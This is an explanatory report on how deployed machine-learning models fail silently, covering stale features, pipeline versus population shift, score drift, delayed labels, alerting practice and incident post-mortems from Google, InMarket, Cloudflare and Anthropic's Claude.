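# How machine-learning models fail in production: stale features, score drift and alerts that are hard to diagnose

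## How a deployed model gets its inputs, and how it fails without crashing

A predictive machine-learning model is a formula that engineers fit to past cases. It takes a list of facts about a person or an event and returns a number, often a probability. Companies use such models to flag card fraud, decide on loans, rank apps and predict which subscribers are about to cancel. Deploying a model means using it on new cases, usually as a service that other software calls many times a day. Ordinary software tends to fail visibly, with an error message or a timeout. A deployed model can also return a wrong number without raising an error, and it can do so for months. This can happen because the facts it receives are old, missing or miscalculated, or because the people they describe have changed.

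The running example is a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music-streaming service (the industry calls this churn). Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) built it on a public dataset from the streaming service KKBOX in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*. The model scores a subscription seven days before it expires and predicts whether the customer will fail to renew within 30 days after expiry.

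### One prediction, from play to label

A customer's music subscription runs out on 8 June. Every time she plays a song, the app records her user ID, the track and the time. The model does not use these records directly. A nightly job adds them up into figures such as plays in the last seven days and saves the result as a dated snapshot. A second job uses her user ID to add her age and country from a profile table; matching rows from two tables like this is called a *join*. A third job translates her payment method code into a payment type and converts what she paid into a common currency. Each resulting value (3 plays last week, age 34, prepaid card) is a *feature*, an input the model uses for a prediction. The jobs, joins and calculations together make up the *feature pipeline*.

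The finished features go into a feature store, which *Managing ML Pipelines* (2021) describes as typically two databases, one for training models and a fast one for live predictions. In Feast, an open-source feature store, the fast database keeps only the latest values for each customer, according to its *Online store* documentation.

On 1 June the model reads her features and returns a *score*, the number a decision rule uses. Leest and colleagues stop at the prediction, but a real service would act on it. Suppose her score is 0.62 and any score above a threshold of 0.5 triggers an e-mail offering a month at half price, so she is sent the offer. The *label*, the true outcome that the model was meant to predict, isn't known until 8 July, because expiry is seven days away and a missed renewal counts as churn only after another 30 days.

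### Where the errors get in

Suppose the nightly job fails on 25 May and nobody restarts it. The customer more or less stops listening the next day. On 1 June the fast store still holds her figures from 24 May, when she was playing 40 songs a week, so her score is 0.08 instead of 0.62 and she gets no offer. This is *feature staleness*, which means the stored value is older than it should be because an update failed or ran late. The read still succeeds because the store holds a value. In Amazon's SageMaker, a record with no expiry time stays in the online store until a newer one overwrites it, according to AWS's *Time to live (TTL) duration for records*. Feast cannot distinguish a value that is a second old from one that is an hour old, according to *Push sources and velocity features*, by the database company Aerospike. Each write carries a timestamp, but the scoring code or a monitor has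 to compare it with a maximum age. An older version of Feast returned a status code with each value, and one of the codes listed in Feast's *Getting online features* marked a value as over its maximum age. That code also helps only if a program acts on it.

Some delay is normal, which makes staleness harder to pin down than it sounds. Rajula (2026), in *Feature Freshness Budgets for Real-Time ML Inference Under Stream Lag*, bounds the age of a served feature by adding up three delays:

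age ≤ L + W + d

Here L is the time events take to enter the pipeline, W is the interval between recomputations and d is the delay in reading the value. If L is three hours, the feature is recomputed daily and d is negligible, a healthy value is between 3 and 27 hours old. A week-old value means that something broke. Rajula ran into a worse version of this problem while building a test pipeline. An early version recomputed a feature only when a new event arrived, so when events stopped, the feature stopped updating and its age grew without limit. This bug would be especially harmful in a churn model, because customers who stop generating events are the ones the model most needs to identify.

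A failed join can replace real values with plausible defaults. Suppose an app update changes the format of user IDs, and the aggregation job no longer finds any plays for some users. The job records zero plays for them. Zero is usually correct for a customer with no play records, so the error doesn't look wrong. When the profile join fails instead, the pipeline may fill in a typical age, so that a large group of customers are suddenly all listed as 33.

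Units and codes can change too. After an update, the billing system may record payments in cents, so that every customer appears to pay a hundred times more. Or a payment code may change meaning, so that prepaid customers appear to pay by direct debit. The values still have the right type, and the payment codes are still on the permitted list.

*Training-serving skew* is a difference between how a feature is computed in training and in live use, and it is often present from the first day. *OpenMLDB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a fraud-detection case from Varo in which "account balance" meant the current balance in the live system but the previous day's balance in the training data. The paper attributes such mismatches to different teams and systems handling the two stages, and reports that checking the two for consistency can take several months or even a year. Almeida, on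 the engineering blog of the bank Nubank, also describes training and serving as separate environments that different people usually maintain. Such skew may produce no noticeable change, because the live feature was wrong in the same way last month. A direct comparison of training and serving exposes it. Zinkevich's *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide to practice at Google, recommends checking that the same example gets exactly the same result in both, and treats a discrepancy as a probable engineering error.

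The last possibility is that the software works correctly but customers' behavior has changed. For example, a rival launches a cheaper service, and people listen less and leave more often. Every feature is still correct, but the model may do badly because it learned from customers who had no such alternative.

The service returns a valid answer in all five cases because a model of this sort produces an output for any row of numbers of the right length. Logistic regression maps any weighted sum into the range from 0 to 1. A model built from decision trees compares each value with learned cut-offs, so an absurd payment of 14,900 lands on the "high" side and yields an ordinary-looking probability. Type checks pass, and uptime and response times stay normal. Rajula writes that in the stale case the pipeline reports success and only the decision is wrong.

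Engineers also design systems to keep returning answers when an input fails, since a missing answer can be worse than a mediocre one. The fraud scorer in *PersonaAgent* (2026) adds information from stored behaviour summaries to a basic score, and if any step of the lookup fails, it returns the basic score alone. That seems like the right choice for card payments, but a lookup failure then no longer shows up as an error. This is presumably why the system separately tracks missing and fallback rates, the age of its snapshots and changes in its scores.

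### Population change and pipeline change

A *distribution shift* is any difference between the data a model receives now and the data its engineers used to build or last check it. Two quantities describe the customers themselves, where X stands for the features and Y for the outcome. P(X) is the distribution of the features, or how common each combination of listening, age, country and payment type is. P(Y|X), read "the probability of Y given X", is how likely each outcome is for customers with given features, for example the share of people with no plays last week who later cancel.

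Shankar and Parameswaran (2021), in *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines*, illustrate the two kinds of shift with a model that predicts whether a New York taxi rider will tip more than 20%. On New Year's Eve a larger share of rides starts near Times Square, so P(X) changes, but a given kind of ride still earns the same tips. In a recession the rides stay the same but people tip less, so P(Y|X) changes, which is called *concept drift*. Shankar and Parameswaran rightly complain that the literature's names for types of shift often conflict. An example from churn prediction is the online game Blade & Soul, which dropped its subscription model and became free to play in December 2016. GIST, a South Korean institute, hosted a contest that tested churn models both on data from near the training period and on data from after the switch, because a model that performs well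 only on the first is costly to maintain.

Both P(X) and P(Y|X) concern what customers really do. The model receives only what the pipeline recorded, which Leest and colleagues write as X*. So there is a third thing that can change, P(X*|X): how the pipeline turns the facts into recorded values. A *population change* is a shift that arises because the people or events have changed, whether in P(X), in P(Y|X) or in both. A *pipeline change* is a shift that arises because the same facts are now recorded or computed differently. (Leest and colleagues call it a change in "materialization".)

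A real change in customer behavior and a data fault can look identical in the recorded data. Leest and colleagues show this with falling listening activity, illustrated here with invented numbers. Of 1,000 customers, 100 played nothing last week, and 60% of them will cancel, compared with 5% of the other 900. The number of customers with zero recorded plays then doubles to 200. Another 100 customers may have stopped listening, in which case they will also cancel at a rate of 60%, or the join may have failed for 100 active customers.

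| | Before | 100 more customers stop listening | Join fails for 100 active customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers with zero recorded plays | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Cancellations in total | 105 | 160 | 105 |
| Share cancelling among recorded zeros | 60% | 60% | 32.5% |

An engineer looking at the activity feature can see only the first row, where the last two columns match. If customers really stopped listening, the model's scores are still right, and the extra offers go to people who should get them. The service has a business problem, and the model needs retraining only if the link between silence and cancelling has also changed. If the join failed, 100 contented customers get a discount they did not need, and the fix is to correct the ID matching and recompute the features. Retraining instead would be a mistake, because the new model would learn that silence means a 32.5% risk and would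 underestimate the risk for customers who really are silent once the join was fixed.

The failed join in the bottom row looks just like concept drift. The relation between *recorded* activity and cancelling has moved from 60% to 32.5%, although P(Y|X) for real activity has not changed. Telling the two apart requires information from outside the feature, such as a flag for whether each join succeeded, the age of each snapshot, or the feature's *lineage*, the record of which tables, jobs and code versions produced it.

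### Score drift

Many teams also monitor a model's output for *score drift*, a gradual change in the distribution of its scores. For example, the average churn score might rise from 0.12 to 0.19 over a quarter. Customers may have changed, or the features may have changed for any of the reasons above. Two other possible causes are in the system itself.

A new model version can shift scores even when customers and features stay the same. The shift can happen all at once, or over several weeks if the company moves customers to the new version in stages. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), which covers language models that grade text, describes three kinds of shift: the scores bunch together until they barely distinguish cases, the ranking changes, or the whole scale moves up or down while the ranking stays the same. Each needs a different remedy, but a single drift statistic doesn't distinguish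 them. Even the mildest kind matters for the churn service. If a new version ranks customers exactly as before but scores everyone 0.1 higher, the service will send more offers at a fixed threshold of 0.5.

The other is the effect of the system's own decisions. Half-price months keep some people subscribed who would have left, and those people return next month with a discount in their payment record and perhaps more listening. Their earlier scores therefore affect their later ones. Zinkevich describes a similar loop in app rankings, where an app gets more clicks because it is ranked first, and those clicks then look like evidence of its quality.

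Steady scores are also weak evidence that a model still works. The model computes scores from features alone, so concept drift that leaves the features unchanged does not change the scores. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes an adversarial case in which fraudsters craft transactions that earn legitimate-looking scores while the real boundary between fraud and honest use has moved.

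### Why nobody can just watch the accuracy

Some systems can catch these faults by comparing predictions with outcomes and alerting when accuracy drops, but the churn service has to wait weeks for its outcomes. If a fault begins on 1 June, the first complete labels for the affected predictions arrive on 8 July, and a full week of labels takes until 14 July. By then the service has sent five or six weeks of misdirected offers.

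Using only the labels that arrive early is misleading. A customer can renew before the 30 days are up but cannot count as churned until then, so every early label is "stayed". Statisticians call the remaining outcomes *censored*, meaning that they had not happened when observation stopped and may or may not happen later. The Blade & Soul contest put a plus sign after the survival times of such players to distinguish them from players who had left. Loans have the same problem over years. Leest and colleagues also use loan-default data that contain only loans with a known ending. They leave out the latest loans because a recent loan appears in the data only if it ended early. Shankar and Parameswaran add that delays can be uneven. For example, a power cut may delay the taxi-meter data from one neighbourhood alone, so the labels that arrive come from an unrepresentative set of rides.

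The system's own actions can also alter the labels. The customer with a score of 0.62 gets her half-price month and renews. Her prediction counts as a false alarm, although she might have left without the offer, so the model looks less accurate as the offers become more effective. The same problem is well studied in medicine, where a high risk score leads clinicians to give preventive treatment, which changes the outcome the model was predicting. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) considers the simple fix of monitoring only untreated patients, and finds that it can raise false alarms about the model, partly because untreated patients disproportionately have low predicted risk. The fix would work even less well for the churn service if every customer scoring above 0.5 got an offer, because there would be no high scorers without an offer to learn from.

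A team can get clean labels by not acting on the model's predictions in a few cases. For spam filters, Zinkevich suggests letting a random 1% of all traffic through unfiltered, so a filter that blocked 75% of the spam would still block at least 74%. The churn service could withhold offers from 1% of its high scorers, though it would lose a few subscribers. A hospital can hardly withhold care in the same way. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023), which uses a model of unplanned hospital readmissions as its example, points instead to causal inference methods that adjust for the treatment statistically.

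In the meantime, most teams monitor the data instead. They compare current features and scores with a *reference window*, an earlier batch of data, and software sends a *drift alert* when a distribution differs from it by more than a set amount. Teams want to detect *harmful shift*, a distribution shift that makes the predictions worse by a margin that matters. *Alert precision* is the share of alerts that point to a real problem, and much of the debate about monitoring is over how low it is and how to raise it.

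There are several kinds of evidence about these failures. Incident reports describe in detail a failure that happened and how people found it, but not how common such failures are. Interviews and surveys show what engineers do about alerts and what they find hard. Measurements over time show how fast features, scores and models age in practice. Statistical theory establishes the limits of what anyone can infer from unlabelled data, however much of it there is. Controlled experiments, in which researchers plant a known fault and measure the result, are the best test of whether a method detects harm, traces a cause or picks the right repair. Monitoring systems in live use show whether these methods work with real traffic, real costs and engineers who have other work to do.

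## Incident reports: what broke, and how it was found

After a serious failure, engineers at many internet companies write a *post-mortem*, an account of what broke, when, and how they fixed it. Google has years of post-mortems for its machine-learning systems. Papasian and Underwood (2020), in *How ML Breaks*, examined the outages of one of the company's largest and oldest pipelines. They classified each outage by whether it was specific to machine learning, and by whether it arose because the pipeline is a *distributed system*, one that spreads its work over many coordinating computers. Most were not specific to machine learning and had more to do with the pipeline being distributed.

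In the talk *Demystifying ML in Production*, McGlohon, another Google engineer, uses 15 years of post-mortems to put the share of outages "inherent to ML" at 30% and the share "inherent to distributed systems" at 40%. An outage might count towards both. The slides don't give the number of incidents, so it is hard to know how reliable the percentages are. According to McGlohon, the usual causes are more mundane: a release that nobody validated properly, overloaded servers, or two systems that interact unexpectedly. Underwood (2021), in *SRE for ML*, adds that once a model is stable, even its quality problems often come from stalled pipelines, resource shortages or bad serving configuration.

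By this classification, the failed nightly job in the churn example would probably not count as a machine-learning outage. A scheduled job stopped, which happens in every kind of software. Only the consequence is unusual, because the service kept returning plausible scores. *Reliable Machine Learning*, an O'Reilly handbook by Underwood and several colleagues, makes a similar distinction. It lists seven common failures of training pipelines, from missing data to broken hardware, and notes that all seven also occur in ordinary data pipelines. But models can also fail silently when some data are missing or their distribution is off.

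Google's review is from 2020 and covers a single pipeline, but later incidents at other companies fit its findings well. None of the cases below was caused by what a model had learned.

### Pipelines that kept reporting success

Shankar and Parameswaran describe a case of stale features at an organisation with a popular mobile app. They present the case as real, though they changed or left out some details because of a non-disclosure agreement. The app's recommender system consists of about 20 prediction tasks that read from the same data sources, and each model takes on the order of 10,000 features. The pipeline that computed the user-ID features had not run successfully for weeks, so the models read old values and did badly on people who had recently signed up.

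The organisation found the problem through a drop in accuracy. Unlike the churn service, it could compare predictions with outcomes fairly soon, but the job had still been down for weeks when it noticed the drop. The delay was probably because old values remain roughly right for established users, so the damage grew only as new users arrived.

A drop in accuracy doesn't show which of 10,000 features is to blame. The organisation was trying out a diagnostic tool that Shankar and Parameswaran propose, which gives each column of data an error score:

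error score = |s − m| / d

Here s is some summary of the column now, such as its share of missing values, and m and d are the mean and standard deviation of that summary over a recent period, such as a week. The user-ID features scored high on missing values, presumably because the stopped job had never computed any values for new users. This looked like corrupted data. For staleness, the tool instead uses how much the column's average has varied lately as s. The average of a regularly refreshed column varies a little, but it barely changes once the refreshing stops. The staleness score was high when the tool computed it for one large region, such as the US, and this led the engineers to the stopped job. Shankar and Parameswaran don't report how far accuracy had fallen or how long the search took.

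The same organisation also released a version of its app in which the audio did not work. People could not engage with the recommended content normally, and accuracy fell again. The data passed checks for format and for impossible negative values. Most of the drift monitors, including one that used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to measure how far apart two distributions are, fired an alert for every column, which did not help in finding the cause. The tool also found unusual behaviour in most columns, but it ranked the ones about sound highest. An on-call engineer guessed that the audio was broken and found the responsible code change in the release log. This was a population change in the sense used here, since the features correctly recorded what people did. The remedy was to repair the app, because retraining would have fitted the models to the behaviour of users who had no sound.

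*Most pipeline monitoring checks if the job ran* (Arun, 2026) describes an undated incident at InMarket, an advertising-data company where Arun was a senior data engineer. InMarket counted the people in each audience that an advertiser might want to reach. An ad network that supplied some of the data renamed a field without warning. InMarket's join relied on that field, so records stopped matching and the counts collapsed. The counts were 40% wrong for eleven days, but every job finished without errors, the results loaded cleanly into the database, and no alert fired. A client noticed that a campaign was performing badly, and the engineers traced the problem to the renamed field.

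These were audience counts rather than model scores, but a model that used them as features would have received the same wrong numbers. The drop probably went unnoticed because no monitor checked the counts. Arun writes that the monitoring looked for crashed jobs, missing files and timeouts, and he lists audience counts among the things he now tracks. His own explanation is that in a system with billions of events a day, a 40% drop can hide inside normal variance for days. This isn't very convincing, since random noise matters less as the number of events grows, though the counts may swing a lot for other reasons, such as the timing of campaigns.

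InMarket had a second failure of this sort when a feed from mobile apps stopped. The storage folder for a given day existed but contained no data files, so the job processed an empty folder, wrote an empty result and finished successfully. Again, a client was the first to notice, after seeing zeros on a dashboard. By then, three days of data were gone. Arun now recommends comparing incoming data with an agreed list of fields before any processing, and counting the files and bytes in a folder instead of checking only that it exists. Either check would take little work, and the first would probably have caught the renamed field on the day it changed.

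### One bad file, a crash and a score of zero

On 18 November 2025 Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between many websites and their visitors, had its worst outage since 2019. The trouble came from the inputs to a machine-learning model. As Cloudflare (2025) explains in its post-mortem, the model gives every request a *bot score*, which website owners can use in rules that block automated visitors. The model depends on a "feature file" that lists the features it should use. Cloudflare regenerates this file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network, because bot operators change their tactics quickly.

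At 11:05 UTC engineers changed the permissions on a database. The query that builds the feature file asked for the columns of a certain table without saying which database it meant, and after the change it also returned the columns of an underlying copy. The file filled up with duplicate rows. The software that reads it had a limit of 200 features, well above the 60 or so in normal use, and the bad file exceeded it. (Cloudflare's numbers don't quite add up here. It writes that the file doubled in size, but twice 60 is only 120.)

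Cloudflare was moving its customers to a new version of its *proxy*, the software that handles each request. The new version crashed on the file, and visitors saw error pages. Given the same file, the old version kept running without errors but gave all traffic a bot score of zero. A low score marks a probable bot, so customers with blocking rules would have turned away many real visitors. Customers on the old version who did not use the scores saw no effect. The incident is therefore close to a controlled comparison of loud and silent failure.

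The crash was easy to detect. According to Cloudflare's timeline, the first errors reached customers at 11:28 and an automated test caught them at 11:31, though the post's opening gives 11:20 as the start. ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors internet services from outside, dates the first failures to about 11:30.

Finding the cause took much longer, and for a while the engineers suspected an attack. The permission change was reaching the database cluster gradually, so every five minutes the query could produce either a good file or a bad one. The network kept recovering and failing again, which is very unusual for an internal error. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, also went down by coincidence, and some of the team took this as a further sign of an attack. Until 13:05 the engineers focused on Workers KV, a storage service where the first symptoms had appeared.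 By 13:37 they were confident that the feature file was the trigger. They stopped producing new files at 14:24 and sent out an older, correct one at 14:30, which restored most traffic. The remaining services were back by 17:06.

The engineers had already reduced the damage at 13:05, before they knew the cause, by switching Workers KV and a login service to an earlier version of the proxy. Cloudflare says the earlier version had the same fault but a smaller impact. In effect, the switch replaced a crash with a wrong score. That was sensible in an emergency, but if all of Cloudflare's customers had been on the old proxy that morning, no wave of error pages would have started the investigation. Cloudflare's email filter also kept running during the outage, but it detected spam less accurately because it had lost access to a source of data on the reputation of internet addresses. Cloudflare observed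 no critical impact on customers from this.

### Claude's bad answers in 2025 and 2026

Quality is even harder to monitor in a language model, because the output is text and most requests never get a label. In August and early September 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's language model, complained that its answers had become worse. Anthropic's own account, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), traces the complaints to three bugs that overlapped in time.

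On 5 August Anthropic's system began sending about 0.8% of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 25 August a misconfiguration on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to words or characters that should hardly ever appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers. At about the same time, an update to the code that picks each next word exposed a fault in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. The fault sometimes removed the most probable word from consideration. Engineers had added a workaround for a related problem in December 2024, and it masked this fault until they removed it in August, believing they had fixed the underlying cause.

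On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the misrouting much more common. At the peak on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted, but on Google's cloud service the share of affected requests stayed below 0.0004%. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that a user sent to a wrong server was likely to be sent back there with the next message, so some users had a run of bad answers while others saw no problem.

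The early complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback, and Anthropic began investigating in late August, according to its post-mortem. McAllister gives several reasons why the company's checks did not reveal the problem. The benchmarks were not sensitive enough, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations in which the bugs appeared. The compiler fault appeared and disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were switched on. And when complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

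Engineers corrected the routing on 4 September, but the fix did not reach every platform until the 18th. On 9 September, Anthropic announced in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had resolved two bugs, and thanked users for the detailed reports that had helped to isolate them. Three days later it added that one of the two had also affected another model, Opus 3.

Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said that it would run them continuously on the live system. Seven months later it had to explain another spell of complaints, this time about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) again blames three separate changes:

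- On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning Claude does before answering, because long waits made the program look frozen. This was a deliberate trade-off and not a bug, and Anthropic reversed it on 7 April after users objected.
- On 26 March it released a change that was meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the deletion was repeated at every later turn in the session, and Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
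- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no loss of quality. A broader set of evaluations later included one with a 3% drop, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April.

The deletion bug had passed human and automated code review, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated internal experiments made it hard to reproduce. Finding the cause took more than a week. Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code, along with the related code they needed for context. Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 didn't. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one bug, and the people running it already knew where to look.

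The faults in 2026 were in the product around the service that runs the models, and the service itself was unaffected. Evaluations of that service alone would not cover such faults, so it would be unfair to conclude that the evaluations promised in 2025 had failed.

### Who noticed first, and what made the search slow

| Incident | First warning | What looked normal | From fault to main repair |
|---|---|---|---|
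| Stale user-ID features | Drop in accuracy | Reads of the old values | Weeks or more |
| InMarket's renamed field | A client | Job status and database loads | About 11 days |
| Cloudflare, new proxy | Automated test | Nothing: visitors saw errors | 3 hours 25 minutes |
| Cloudflare, old proxy | Not reported | Responses without errors | The same, thanks to the crash |
| Claude, misrouted requests | Users | Benchmarks and performance metrics | 30 days |
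| Claude Code, deleted reasoning | Users | Code review, tests and staff use | 15 days |

In the three cases where people outside the company gave the first warning, the fault lasted 11 to 30 days. Underwood (2021) writes in *Nothing to Recommend It* that many machine-learning incidents first come to light in public because model quality is so hard to monitor.

The monitors that failed to fire mostly checked whether a job had been completed. At InMarket, the job ran and the folder existed, so no alert fired. Anthropic tested the quality of the output, but its tests in 2025 were too coarse to catch the problems, and in 2026 its staff often weren't using the same build as the public. The broken-audio case shows that sensitive monitors aren't enough either, because they detected the change but fired for every column.

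An obvious failure can still be hard to diagnose. Cloudflare detected its failure in three minutes, but took about two more hours to trace it to the feature file, and then under an hour to repair it. At InMarket, nearly all the delay seems to have come before the client complained.

Intermittent faults were especially hard to find. Engineers normally test an explanation by checking whether the symptom appears and disappears with the suspected cause. That test is unreliable when a symptom comes and goes on its own. Cloudflare's network recovered by itself every few minutes, and the same prompt to Claude could work in one request and fail in the next. When several bugs were active at once, a correct explanation of one group of complaints also looked wrong when applied to the others.

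The cause was usually a reasonable change that someone had made for a purpose unrelated to the model. Cloudflare's engineers gave database users explicit access to some underlying tables, an ad network renamed a field, and Anthropic rebalanced its servers. The engineers looking at the symptoms had no quick way to see what had changed upstream. In the broken-audio case, the release log confirmed the cause once an engineer had an idea of what to look for.

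Sometimes no such change exists. In the main story of Underwood's talk, an online yarn shop's recommendations have turned "weird" and its revenue has fallen. (He based it on a real outage but disguised the details, so it is more an illustration than a data point.) Customer support and finance report the problem, and no automatic alert has fired. An engineer finds that the model has trained on recent data and that there are no serving errors and no training-serving skew. She and a colleague then compare 100,000 searches from that day with 100,000 from four weeks earlier. The weather has turned warm, customers want lighter yarn, and the best supplier of it has almost nothing in stock. The recommender can't suggest products that the shop doesn't have. The engineer could not have found this by looking only at the model and its pipeline; she had to talk to support, finance, the modelling team,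 the reliability engineers and the retail managers.

### Which failures become public

Companies decide which failures to write about. Willison, in *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*, quotes Anthropic as saying that it doesn't typically share this much technical detail, but that the scope and complexity of the problems justified an exception. The 2026 post also came amid public anger. Fortune (2026) reported that some heavy users had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Cloudflare could hardly have kept quiet, because visitors to its customers' sites had seen the error pages. Clesio (2020), in *Machine Learning Operations Active Failures, Latent Conditions*, complains of survivorship bias in the field, where talks and papers mostly present what worked and almost nobody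 discloses what went wrong.

An example with invented numbers shows how misleading the public record could be. Suppose a group of companies has 10 crashes and 100 silent faults in a year. They notice all of the crashes and publish post-mortems on five. They notice only 20 of the silent faults and publish a post-mortem on one. A reader would count five crashes for every silent fault, when there were actually ten silent faults for every crash. Publishing more post-mortems would not correct this, because the companies cannot write about the 80 silent faults they never noticed.

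The Google review is better in this respect because it drew on the company's own post-mortems rather than on what Google chose to publish. But somebody still had to notice a fault and consider it serious enough to write up, so the 30% is a share of *recognised* outages. Silent faults in the data are the most likely to be missing, and the true share of failures peculiar to machine learning could therefore well be higher.

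Arun uses the InMarket incident to argue for checking data on arrival, and Shankar and Parameswaran use theirs to illustrate a tool they are proposing. There is no particular reason to doubt either account, but neither includes data that an outsider could check. Shankar and Parameswaran would also have been less likely to include a story in which their tool pointed to the wrong column.

Even a frank post-mortem can cover the visible part of a failure much better than the silent part. Cloudflare's post-mortem charts error responses over the whole day and gives a timeline to the minute, but it has only a few sentences on the scores of zero and doesn't estimate how many real visitors Cloudflare's customers turned away.

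## What engineers say in interviews and surveys

Post-mortems contain little about an ordinary week of monitoring, when most alerts need no action and an engineer has to decide which ones to open. Researchers have interviewed and surveyed engineers to learn about this work.

*Operationalizing Machine Learning* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 18 engineers who looked after models in production, in fields from advertising to self-driving cars. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller account of the same interviews, but it relabels the participants, so readers could easily mistake them for 18 new people. The researchers held the interviews by video call in 2021 and 2022, and each lasted 45 to 75 minutes. They first recruited through their own contacts, which favoured large companies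 in the western United States, then advertised online and ended up with six engineers each from small, medium and large companies.

For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues held seven focus groups with 37 people at six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. (Some of the same researchers later built the KKBOX churn model.) They showed each group a poster of a typical system and asked how real incidents had surfaced and how the team had found the cause. Nearly all the participants were data scientists or machine-learning engineers. None described themselves as data engineers, who usually run the tables and jobs that feed a model.

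The third study, *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025), reports questionnaire answers from 91 practitioners in 11 countries. The researchers recruited 63 of them mainly through LinkedIn messages and paid the other 28 through Prolific, a site that supplies survey participants. About a third of all respondents lived in Pakistan, and just over half had worked with machine learning for three years or less.

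### Corrupted data, slow drift and daily retraining

Shankar and colleagues ranked the data problems described by the engineers they interviewed by frequency. Late labels came first, then missing or corrupted data, and gradual natural drift came last. The order of the first two doesn't mean much because the paper cites six engineers for each. The 2024 version leaves the ranking out. The low position of natural drift surprised the researchers and is more interesting, because so much research on monitoring is about drift.

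The engineer who complained most about late labels worked in finance, where labels took at least two weeks to arrive and sometimes never came. The engineer could not understand why no monitoring tool dealt with this. A small language-processing company had spent two to three years building a process for labelling live data by hand. Two engineers who had worked on recommender systems did not have the problem, because they could label each suggestion by whether the user clicked on it.

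Engineers described many kinds of corrupted data. One company received tables that were supposed to be the same, but their headers kept moving. At another, the value that the pipeline filled in for missing features had become corrupted. An engineer on a recommender system found that half the entries in one feature had been missing for a "long time". Most of these are pipeline changes as this report uses the term. Several engineers also put the Covid-19 pandemic in this group, although it was a population change. They seem to have feared sudden change, whatever its source.

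Seven engineers said, roughly, that slow drift worried them less because they retrained their models so often. One of them, at a company that makes a website builder, could not think of a good example of natural drift causing trouble. An engineer at a cybersecurity company retrained every day, so an out-of-date model would do damage for a day at most. The daily schedule was mainly for convenience, since one job could process the new data and train the model. No interviewee had a scientific method for choosing how often to retrain. One described the choice as "finger to the wind". Another started a new training run whenever the last one finished, every three or four hours.

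It is hard to know how far to trust the engineers on this, because an engineer who replaces the model every day never sees an old one fail. Other researchers have measured how much accuracy models lose with age. Retraining also needs labels, and in the churn service a label is complete only 37 days after the prediction. A model retrained on 1 June could therefore use no complete labels for predictions made after 25 April, so daily retraining would not yet have helped if a rival had launched a cheaper service in May.

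Some parts of a system also stay the same when the model is retrained. An engineer in cloud computing had a feature that sorted a continuous quantity into ranges. As the data changed, the boundaries became useless and the predictions went wrong. An engineer at the language-processing company had to keep updating the code that prepared text, because the common words changed. Shankar and colleagues conclude that anything that summarises data, including the data checks, needs refitting from time to time.

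Frequent retraining can do harm. The financial-technology team in the focus groups described temporary events that got into its training data. The model adapted to these events, and its performance fell when they ended. A model retrained every day is also more likely to learn from a corrupted table before anyone notices the corruption.

### Why a meaningful alert is hard to write

An alert needs a quantity to track and a rule for deciding when its value is bad. An engineer in cloud computing told Shankar and colleagues that the infrastructure for the rule was easy enough to build, but that nobody knew what values the rule should use.

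A fixed limit catches impossible values, such as a negative customer age, with almost no false alarms. Missing ages are harder to judge. The model can still make reasonable predictions when a few customers have no recorded age, and no particular share of missing ages separates a nuisance from a failure. To detect gradual changes, teams measured the distance between a feature's historical and current distributions, but this produced far too many alerts. None of the 18 engineers had found a setting between limits that missed too much and distance measures that flagged too much.

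Part of the difficulty is the number of alerts. Teams often put one on every feature and every prediction, and with enough of them, some will fire by chance on a normal day. Even a team with only one feature would struggle to choose a threshold. Suppose the churn team wants an alert when the share of customers with zero recorded plays rises too far. To choose between 10% and 50% as the threshold, it would have to check which past rises came with worse predictions. The labels needed for that check arrive weeks later, and there may be very few real failures to learn from. The engineer on the recommender system could remember only one alert in years that was serious enough to get up for at night.

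An alert threshold that works well at first may not keep working. A member of the financial-technology team said it was easy to track when a metric went up or down, but the tricky part was that metrics "naturally go up or down". For example, a threshold chosen in a quiet month can trigger an alert every day during a sale.

Some companies had bought monitoring services, but the engineers found the statistics hard to interpret or act on. The finance engineer used them mostly for self-protection, to have a slight shift in user behaviour to point to if somebody asked why performance had dropped. The service probably could not have prevented the drop. There is little evidence to set against this complaint. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 published descriptions of a monitoring approach or tool, only nine of which included an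 evaluation in live production.

### Alert fatigue and knowledge that leaves with people

At many of these companies, one engineer at a time is on call for a model, usually for a week or two. *Alert fatigue* sets in during these shifts. Engineers receive so many unimportant alerts that they stop paying attention or switch them off, and may then miss an important one. The engineer at the language-processing company said, "People [were] getting bombed with these alerts."

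The engineer on the recommender system ignored most alerts and guessed that 90% of them "aren't immediate". The guess was from memory and was about urgency, so it does not mean that alert precision was 10%. An alert that a feature table is a day late may be correct and still not need attention until morning.

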